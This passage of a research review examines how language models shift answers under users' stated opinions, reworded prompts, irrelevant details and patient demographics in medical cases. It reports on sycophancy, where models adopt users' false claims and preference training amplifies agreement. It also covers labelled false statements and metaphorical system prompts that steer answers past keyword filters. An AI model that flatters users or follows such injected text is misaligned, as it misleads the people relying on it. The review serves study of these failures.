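The user's opinion moved the model 10 points further than a stranger's did, and the model's final answer was 18 points above the one that follows from its own numbers. A stranger's opinion is evidence too, so any extra shift for the user is hard to justify unless users are better informed than strangers.

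The next table gives the average shifts in log-odds for six models.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model moved further for the user, but the amounts varied widely. Starting from 50%, a shift of 1.16 leads to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 leads to only 52%.

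The comparison with the implied posterior is less informative. When a model's answer was already too high, a user's opinion that raised it necessarily increased the error. When the answer was too low, the opinion usually reduced the error. Atwell and colleagues rightly don't count this reduction as better reasoning.

The target also leaves out the user's opinion and reflects only the willingness to compromise, so a model that gives the opinion any weight can look inconsistent. The experimenter could fix this by also asking the model how often users predict a deal when one follows and when none does. Suppose the model estimates 70% and 50%. The opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the implied probability from 67% to 74%. An answer of 85% would still be too high.

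Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to be more consistent. BayesSFT trains the model on whichever of its own answers came closest to the implied posteriors. BayesDPO shows it two candidate answers and rewards the more consistent one. Both methods reduced the error. BayesSFT cut the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had started to follow other people's opinions too. BayesDPO reduced the combined effect of an opinion more reliably.

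### Whether the stated probabilities mean much

BASIL depends on numbers that a model produces on request, and these numbers are inconsistent with each other. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the stated and implied posteriors typically differed by about 30 percentage points. When Atwell and colleagues reworded the request to ask Claude Haiku 4.5 how many times out of ten it would say yes, instead of asking for a percentage, its typical error rose from 27 points to 50. About 17% of the implied posteriors were exactly 0 or 100%, which no further evidence could change.

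Atwell and colleagues answer that they are measuring what a model tells people, regardless of what goes on inside it. This is a fair defence when users ask for percentages, but most users read prose. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) therefore estimates probabilities from ordinary replies. Two AI judges read each reply and estimate what odds someone who expressed that attitude would consider fair. Other judgments place the user's message on the same scale. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's log-odds. If a user's apparent belief moves from 50% to 90%, a model with a score of 28 moves from 50% to about 65%.

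Among leading models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took a claim for granted, scores rose to 19 for Claude Fable 5 and up to 70 for other models. Botas and colleagues treat zero as the ideal, so they removed prompts that contained new evidence and chose claims on which users are unlikely to know more than the model. The exact scores are uncertain because every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation when one AI system wrote the prompts than when another did.

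A model can be consistent and still be sycophantic, and better ways of measuring its confidence would not solve this problem. Suppose a model gives a 5% prior that 111 is prime, and estimates that a user would claim this 90% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. These figures imply a posterior of 83%, so a model that switched to "yes" would pass the consistency test. Its mistake is to assume that users would almost never make the claim if it were false. Atwell and colleagues show how to correct a model's priors against known outcomes, but their method leaves the likelihoods as they are. To catch this kind of sycophancy, someone would have to find out how often users who make such claims are right.

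### Training on human approval

The older explanation traces sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and examined the preference data behind this kind of training. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

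Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference grows in training. In an idealised version of the process, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(β × r(x, y)),

where r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, and the rate rises to 40%. A model that never agreed to begin with would have nothing to amplify.

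They then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. Although the reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts, a model trained with such a reward was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

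Raters can favor answers that repeat a user's misconception without wanting flattery, because raters who share the misconception will think those answers are correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three collections of human preferences, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

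The two explanations could both be true, and Shapira is the first author of papers on both. Human approval may have taught models to give users' claims too much weight, and models may apply that weight when they update on what a user says. Approval training would explain why models follow a user more than an equally uninformed stranger, but not why they follow a textbook more than the user, or why, as Ma and colleagues found, the same reference note corrected fewer mistakes when it began with "I think". A direct test would compare how much users and strangers influence the same model before and after preference training.

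### When users hear their own belief back

Sycophancy can also mislead a user who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers someone who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples that fit it. The user updates by Bayes' rule but assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world.

Suppose the user is looking for the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers rising by two", which allows 10 possible sequences, and "any even numbers", which allows 100. The user suggests the first rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits. The user treats this example as a random draw from the sequences the true rule allows, which would make it ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. Their confidence in the first rule therefore rises to 91%, and then to 99%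 after a second such example. If the second rule is true, nine out of ten random examples would have refuted the first.

Batista and Griffiths prove that if users pick hypotheses in proportion to how likely they find them, their average belief doesn't change after they see such an example. As a group they get no closer to the truth, but each user grows more confident in the hypothesis they suggested.

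In the experiment, 557 people had three rounds to guess a rule from three-number sequences supplied by GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each round.

| Sequences the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
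| Chosen to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the user but none about which sequences to offer, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Flattery therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. In the random group, 16% dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in confidence. The puzzle had low stakes, and people may respond differently when the chatbot confirms a political or medical belief.

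The same error can arise when a user and a model exchange opinions. Suppose a user who is 75% sure of a claim tells the model they believe it, and the model agrees. If the user thinks the model is right 80% of the time, they treat its agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and become 92% sure. But if the model would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should stay at 75%.

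Giving the user's opinion exactly the right weight would reduce this problem but not remove it. The model's answer would still include the user's view, so the user would count it twice, as the clinician did with the patient's history. As in the criminalist's paradox, the answer could be more accurate but less useful as a second opinion. Users who want an independent view can ask before saying what they think.

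## Reworded prompts and irrelevant details

A user's opinion usually provides at least a little evidence about the answer, but many changes to a prompt provide none. Writing "(1)" instead of "A:" before an answer option has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't affect which option a model picks. Researchers disagree about how much of the shift they have measured from such changes is real, and some changes that look irrelevant turn out to carry information.

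| Change | Example | How it could matter after all |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | "(1)" instead of "A:" before an option | It almost never should |
| Paraphrase | "accurate" instead of "factually correct" | The new words may ask for something slightly different |
| Order of options | The right answer moves from first to last | People often list their favourite first |
| Irrelevant sentence | A sum about fruit mentions that some of it is small | The speaker may have had a reason to mention it |
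| Leftover conversation | Earlier messages on another subject | Earlier messages can show what a later question means |

### Early results

Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting alone could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some benchmarks. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes this result and a study by Shi and colleagues of models that judge which of two texts is better. Across twelve models and more than 100,000 judgments, the order of the texts affected the verdict, most of all when the two were close in quality. A judge that can't tell two answers apart loses no accuracy by always choosing the first, but a developer who always put their own product's answer first would win those comparisons.

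Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding irrelevant clauses like this one reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

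The models in the formatting and arithmetic studies are now at least two years old. Newer comparisons haven't found one kind of model that is reliably steady. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested 50 open models on pairs of templates with the same meaning, and no model family was best throughout.

### Whether the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable one as the model's answer, without letting the model write a reply. Another method searches the model's reply for an answer in a fixed format, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently.

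They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 templates, and used another model to score the replies. The scoring model received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the two answers matched. They compared its scores with those from the older methods where available.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a science test in which most questions have four options. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would give, to 90% depending on the template. With the judge, its average was 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The model could evidently answer most of the questions even with the templates that produced low log-likelihood scores. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent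 expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's, so a scorer doesn't have to be an AI model to avoid the problem.

This is convincing evidence about average accuracy, but an average can stay steady while changes in individual answers cancel out. Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 templates led to the same mark on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So on about a quarter of all the questions, at least one wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, though Hua and colleagues present these figures as signs of stability.

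Marks are more likely to differ somewhere among twelve wordings than between any two of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.67 for GPQA, which implies that two templates led to different marks on at most 16% of questions on average. That is far less alarming than a swing of 65 points, but it would still matter to someone who asks a question only once.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that researchers who use one model to score another need to know how much the scorer's verdicts depend on wording.

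### The noise floor

To measure how much rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdicts, researchers first need to know how often the verdicts change when the prompt stays the same, a rate called the *noise floor*. Setting the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, to zero lowers the noise floor but may not remove it, because the provider's computers can still produce small differences between runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore runs the same 150 tasks five times at temperature zero and also tries four rewordings of each.

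In *JudgeSense*, each judge evaluates every item four times, twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 250 summaries for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Its rating changed for 21 summaries on average when the prompt was repeated exactly, and for 66 when the prompt was reworded. The rewording therefore accounts for about 45 of the 66 changes, or 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 24).

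The table shows the same calculation for five of the 25 judges.

| Judge | Coherence ratings changed, same prompt | Coherence ratings changed, reworded | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.8% | 16.0% | 6.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 16.8% | 7.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.4% | 26.4% | 18.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 33.2% | 33.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 38.4% | 5.4 points |

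DeepSeek V4 Flash has the smallest excess, but that doesn't make it the judge least affected by wording. It is so inconsistent to begin with that the test can hardly detect an effect. Suppose a judge answers "yes" with probability p under one wording and q under another. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on which wording it is, and the average of these is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the average from the first expression gives

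excess disagreement = (p − q)².

A judge that goes from never saying "yes" to always saying it has an excess of 100%, but one whose chance of saying "yes" rises by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, has an excess of only 4%. To avoid this problem, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret any result where the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. An experimenter can also run each prompt many times and compare the shares of "yes", or use the model's probabilities if the provider makes them available.

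Among judges steady enough to interpret, rewording changed an average of an extra 18% of coherence ratings, 6% of verdicts on whether a statement was true, and 3–5% of choices between two texts. Coherence still showed the largest effect when the researchers reduced its five-point scale to two grades, so the scale's additional options don't fully explain the difference.

These results don't overturn Hua and colleagues' argument. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to recognise a match, which is easier than rating coherence. Human markers also mostly agreed with the judge. But scoring with a model doesn't remove wording effects when the task calls for an opinion.

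Testing whether a particular detail matters also takes more than repeating the prompt, because adding the detail changes the wording, and the model may be responding to that. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. They tested two Llama models on medical questions with edits to details such as the patient's writing style. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the noise from repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were not clearly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The effect of a paraphrase also depends on how much of the text it changes. On one question, the smaller model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%.

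### A label in front of the same sentence

Changing a single word can have a much larger effect than paraphrasing. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, took 500 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, and put a false statement such as "The answer is (B)" before each one. They changed only the label in front of the statement. The last three columns of the table show how often each model gave the false answer.

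| Model | Accuracy without the statement | No label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 72% | 96% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77% | 45% | 75% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 61% | 81% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29% | 73% | 85% | 32% |

The labels carry meaning, so a shift in this direction is reasonable. "Instruction: The answer is (B)" can be read as an order to reply with B, and obeying it doesn't necessarily mean the model's judgment has changed. An example of how to answer doesn't have to be true. GPT-5.5 also responded to how the labels were combined. It followed the statement 83% of the time after "Reference:", but only 28% of the time when the whole reference was inside an example.

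The size of the shift is harder to justify. GPT-5.5 followed an unlabelled, unsupported sentence on 72% of the questions. Because it was right 85% of the time on its own, it should on average switch only for a source that is right at least that often. Nothing in the prompt suggested such a source. Putting "Reference:" in front of the sentence isn't evidence of one either, since anyone can type the word.

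Llama-3-8B is the clearest case of a spurious shift. It gave the false answer 73% of the time with no label and 88% of the time after the label "Zorple:", a word the researchers made up.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, could work out the answers to arithmetic problems itself, and it never adopted the wrong answer from a misleading earlier solution in the prompt. How easily a label sways a model on knowledge questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on problems it can check for itself.

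### Prompts designed to be irrelevant

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for system prompts that improve a model's answers without mentioning the task. Their search had four steps:

1. A model wrote 24 candidate prompts in an odd style, such as a ritual or a night watchman's orders, and a filter rejected any that contained words connected with the task.
2. The researchers tried the candidates on sample questions and kept the best five.
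3. The model wrote 24 variations on those five, and the researchers repeated the selection for three rounds.
4. They chose a winner on a second set of questions and measured its accuracy on a third.

They did this for four open models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. For the largest, Qwen3.5-27B, average accuracy with the odd prompts was 73%. The best of seven standard prompts, which include asking the model to think step by step, reached 60%, and a program that tailors prompts to each task reached 68%. For the three smaller models, the odd prompts did only about as well as the best alternative.

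Part of the gain may come from the length limit. The researchers cut every answer off after 256 tokens, and a model that hasn't finished by then gets no credit. Standard prompts encourage long reasoning, while many of the odd ones ask for short answers. A prompt that worked well for Qwen3.5-27B on all seven benchmarks told it to leave out any introduction, conclusion or explanation. Prompts made mostly of gibberish did just as well on GPQA, but they too contained phrases such as "No extra text". Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

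Many of the prompts also aren't irrelevant. One describes four tiles falling into a tray where only one of them fits the empty slot. This describes a multiple-choice question fairly well, and a filter for forbidden words can't catch it.

The same applies to the prompts that Batorski and colleagues used to steer models towards particular answers. One describes a cave where only the first breath makes a visible cloud, and adds that when someone offers a series of options, only the first is felt. With such prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92% when told outright to pick the first answer. It appears to have understood the metaphor and followed it, but it didn't do the same with more obscure hints. Prompts that hinted at prime numbers produced a prime answer 15% of the time, compared with 66% for a direct order.

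Someone who checks prompts for suspicious keywords could miss instructions like these, which is a real concern. But the experiment is weak evidence that irrelevant text can control a model, and it included no leading commercial models.

### Background facts and leftover conversation

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes some larger commercial models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. The researchers placed either a background fact or a simulated earlier conversation before questions from existing benchmarks, then measured the switch-to-wrong rate.

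On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, background facts that didn't contain the answer produced a rate of 27%, higher than the rates from false claims or from asking "Are you sure?" Simulated conversations produced rates above 17% on HealthBench and between 2.5% and 12.5% on a test of harmful requests. The GPT-5 models did better than the Gemini models throughout, and Mistral's largest model was less steady than its smaller ones.

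It's hard to know how much of this the added text caused. Kondrup and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the answers, and they describe no repeats of the original prompts. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, it would miss 20% of the questions it had answered correctly when asked them again. They averaged their results over five runs, which makes the rate more precise but doesn't remove these random errors from it. On HealthBench, another model marks the answers, so inconsistent marking could also add to the total.

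Some of the background facts were relevant. One problem is to count the sums of money for which a "greedy" method, which always takes the largest coin that fits, uses the fewest possible coins. The added fact, which is true and slightly helpful, is that this method often fails for certain sets of coins.

Earlier conversation is also hard to classify, because a follow-up such as "What about children?" depends on the messages before it. But when the last question stands alone, an earlier chat about a holiday should not affect whether the answer is right. Strong models can make this kind of distinction, as GPT-5 did when it almost completely ignored reports about a patient's knees and wrists.

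### When two prompts ask the same thing

An experiment on wording needs prompts that have the same meaning, but few differently worded prompts do. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how original models' ideas are, includes several versions of a request to describe a creature from another planet. One version replaces "creature" with "organism", which also covers plants and bacteria. Another says that the creature "evolved" there, which rules out a robot. If a model describes a moss in response to the first version and an animal in response to the second, it may be responding appropriately to a difference in meaning.

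Even Bellibatlu and colleagues, who were strict about this, can't be sure that their paired instructions mean the same thing. In one pair, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate". The statement that the Sun is 150 million kilometres away is correct enough for most purposes, but someone could reasonably hesitate to call such a round number accurate. An automatic check confirmed that both instructions in each pair allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one template had swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so judges looked inconsistent when they were right. No independent person has confirmed that the two instructions in each of the new version's 40 pairs ask for the same judgment.

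The problem is worse in medicine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in wording can affect how reliable a patient seems or which illnesses are plausible, and that no rewording of a case is certain to keep its meaning. When a paraphrase changes the meaning, their baseline includes some legitimate shifts in judgment. Those shifts raise the baseline that the edit under test has to exceed, so the experiment may miss a real effect.

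Formatting and the order of options are easier to control than paraphrases, because the experimenter can change them without changing the wording of the question. If either change has a large effect that is above the noise floor and the scoring is sensible, that is better evidence of a fault than the same effect from a paraphrase.

### Why someone would mention it

People usually mention a detail for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is being relevant and use this to work out what the speaker means. A student who reads that five kiwis were small may therefore suspect that the small ones don't count. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, which strengthens the suspicion.

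But the mention is evidence about what the speaker wants to know, not about how many kiwis there are. When a question has two readings, a model can reasonably use the detail to choose between them. If the boy asks how many kiwis he can sell to a shop that refuses small fruit, the answer is 185. If he asks how many he has, the answer is 190, whatever his reason for mentioning the small ones, because they are still kiwis.

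Yang and colleagues unintentionally provide a harder case. As a second baseline, they added a sentence they considered irrelevant to each medical case: "A family member came with me to the appointment." One question was whether the patient could manage at home. A companion could mean that the patient has help at home, or that they were too ill to travel alone. A doctor might well consider either possibility, so a small shift in the model's answer would be defensible, but a large one would not, because the two possibilities support opposite answers.

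The assumption that a detail is relevant also depends on somebody having chosen to include it. If a clinic's form always records who came to the appointment, the entry is still a fact about the patient, but it doesn't suggest that anyone thought it important. The same is true when software pastes an old report into the prompt or a search tool returns a loosely related page. A model that treats such text as a hint from the user is wrong about what the user intended.

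The model often can't tell whether a person included a detail on purpose. It can still answer the question as written and add how the answer would change if the detail matters, for instance that the boy has 190 kiwis, 185 of them full-sized. It can't add this on a test that accepts only a number or a letter.

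## A patient's sex, race, income and writing style

Replacing "man" with "woman" in a medical case, unlike changing its format, often gives a model evidence about the answer. Age and sex change the probability of many diseases, and income may determine which treatments a patient can afford. The same details can also prejudice the answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 67% of the men and 60% of the women received a painkiller. A model that learned medicine from doctors' writing may have learned such habits along with the facts about disease.

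Researchers usually look for prejudice with a *demographic swap test*, a paired test that changes only the patient's group. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that such a test can show that the group label changed the diagnosis, but not why. The test also can't show whether the label should have changed the diagnosis. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that researchers have to decide this separately for each medical use, because some demographic details are highly relevant to diagnosis and treatment.

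A model that ignored every label would pass all swap tests and still make mistakes. For *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models treat groups differently when they should. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men but not women. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at making such distinctions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Models did better when they had to identify any relevant difference before deciding.

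### The same message in another style

A patient's writing style should usually matter less than their sex. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 cancer cases and 147 posts from an online medical forum, excluding sex-specific conditions. They rewrote each in nine ways and had four models, including GPT-4, reply to the patient. Llama-3-8B, one of the four, then recorded whether each reply, including its own, advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test.

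The table shows results for advice to manage at home. Each figure is the increase, in percentage points, over the result when the researchers ran the original message again. The last column uses clinicians' answers as the standard. These were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the forum posts.

| Rewrite | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
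| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Suppose a model recommends that the patient manage at home in 90% of runs with the original message and 80% with the rewrite. The first column would then show an increase of 8 points.

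The last three rows are the best evidence of a fault, because those changes came from simple text-editing rules that left the patient's account unchanged. Llama-3-8B, a small model, wrote the colourful and uncertain versions and may have altered the account. Even a faithful rewrite can matter, because a patient who sounds unsure whether they had chest pain gives weaker evidence of it.

Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so a drop in other errors must have offset the increase in patients wrongly told to stay at home. That looks more like a change of threshold than a loss of medical knowledge. But in a separate test of 1,333 diagnostic cases, every rewrite the researchers tried reduced accuracy, by about 7 points on average.

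Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Even if a patient's sex should affect the model's answer, that effect shouldn't depend on spacing.

In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with physicians who read the same rewrites. They collected 7,356 judgments from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case, and scored the answers against the majority view of three physicians on the original version. GPT-4o agreed with that view on 91.7% of original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the cases were rewritten in colourful language.

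The researchers then kept only the cases where the rewrite didn't change the physicians' majority view. On these, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. This selection makes the physicians look steady, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, but it doesn't explain why the models got worse.

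In this follow-up study, the models recommended too much care, and rewriting often increased that tendency. The earlier study found a shift towards too little care. Style apparently makes the advice less reliable, but doesn't consistently shift it towards more or less care. All five models in the follow-up are more than a year old, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

### The same emergency with a different patient

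*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared without a label and with each of 23 labels for race, income, gender identity or sexual orientation. The models judged how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, where to treat them and whether they needed a mental health assessment. When the study was published in Nature Medicine in 2025, it covered 1,000 cases in 32 versions and more than 1.7 million answers. It compared those answers with a baseline derived from physicians and with each model's own answer to the unlabelled case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*.

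According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients.

The effects varied greatly with the question. When Omar and colleagues combined the results from all the models in the 2024 version, the labels that significantly raised urgency did so by less than two percentage points. But GPT-4o's average score for recommending a mental health assessment rose by 0.84 when the patient was homeless. If "no" and "yes" are one point apart, it recommended an assessment for at least 84% of homeless patients. Some mental illnesses may be more common among homeless people, which would justify a small increase, but hardly an assessment for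 nearly everyone who arrives with a broken wrist or a cough.

The imaging result is harder to defend. The task was to identify which tests the patient needed. Income may affect whether a patient can pay for a CT scan, but it has little bearing on whether a head injury calls for one. A model can recommend the scan and mention a cheaper alternative, but if it leaves the scan out, the patient won't know it was an option.

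The unlabelled case isn't a perfect standard either. A model that correctly used a label to revise a diagnosis would also appear biased, because its answer would differ from the one it gave without the label.

Results for newer models are mixed. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, made male and female versions of 9,346 real emergency records and tested five models on them. Swapping the sex, along with an invented first name, changed the assigned urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer most often, but about equally in each direction, so a high rate of change doesn't necessarily mean that one sex gets worse care. When the researchers removed name, age and sex, Gemini-3-Flash's rate of change fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as its noise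 floor.

The same researchers' study of pain treatment, published in November 2026, found almost no differences by race or sex. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, either stating the patient's race and sex or implying them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for multiple testing. On the clinician's cases, average pain ratings never differed by more than 0.17 points out of 10. The results for opioids were less precise, so modest differences remain possible. The choice of model mattered far more, with the share of answers recommending the high dose for the same white man ranging from 6% to 93%.

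Their results also show how a swap test can mislead. One small model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's when the prompt gave only a name. Nearly all the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. With Todd Walsh as the comparison, the difference fell from 0.13 points to 0.01. A study with one name per group could have reported the effect of that name as an effect of race or sex.

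*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, another recent audit, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assess 705 dental X-rays with different labels for race and sex. The labels had statistically significant effects on some recommendations, but the largest effect on any graded outcome was less than 6% of the width of one grade. The newer studies together suggest that the problem depends on the model and the task, and that a good result on pain ratings is weak evidence of a good result on triage.

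### A headache and a kidney stone

A 25-year-old has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure around the brain. One possible diagnosis is idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises without a tumour or other visible cause. Changing the patient from a man to a woman should change the diagnosis, because IIH is five to nine times as common in women and mostly affects those of childbearing age.

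Suppose IIH accounts for one in five such cases among young men, and the other causes are equally common in both sexes. The odds of IIH are then 1 to 4 for a man, a probability of 20%. For a woman, the odds are between 5 to 4 and 9 to 4, a probability of 56% to 69%.

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave this case to three models, 30 times for each combination of age and sex. The table shows how often they sent the patient to an emergency room.

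| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 38 | Woman, 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 93% | 73% |

At 65, when IIH is rare, men and women got the same advice. Wong concludes that the models diagnosed IIH in young women and treated it as less urgent. He thinks the diagnosis was reasonable but the lower urgency was a mistake, because IIH can permanently damage sight and these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever their cause.

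The worked example supports Wong. Even for the young woman, causes other than IIH have a probability of at least 31%, and some of them, such as a tumour, are dangerous to miss. Justifying the lower urgency would take evidence that waiting does much less harm to young women with these symptoms than to young men. However, he didn't ask clinicians to judge the case, so his experiment can't show which emergency rate is right. Many of the replies that sent women to a doctor's appointment also called for prompt or urgent assessment.

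In another case, from Young and Matthews's pain study, a 38-year-old has sudden pain that began three hours ago and runs from the left side to the groin. The patient has vomited twice, can't sit still and has blood in their urine. At this stage, sex can affect the diagnosis, since a twisted ovary can cause similar pain. If a CT scan then shows a stone blocking the tube from the left kidney, changing the patient's sex should no longer change the diagnosis, unless there is evidence that such scans are wrong more often in one sex.

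A patient's sex alone should not change the painkiller or its dose. A positive pregnancy test could justify a different drug, and a low body weight could justify a smaller dose, but a doctor can check both without relying on the patient's sex. The patient's pain rating is also better evidence of their pain than their race or sex. When Young and Matthews included that rating in a pilot study, two of the four models copied it every time, so race and sex made no difference to those two models' answers.

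### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors can't always get such direct evidence easily. They judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A widely used equation from 2009 also included age, sex and whether the patient was Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR.

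The version introduced in 2021 leaves out race:

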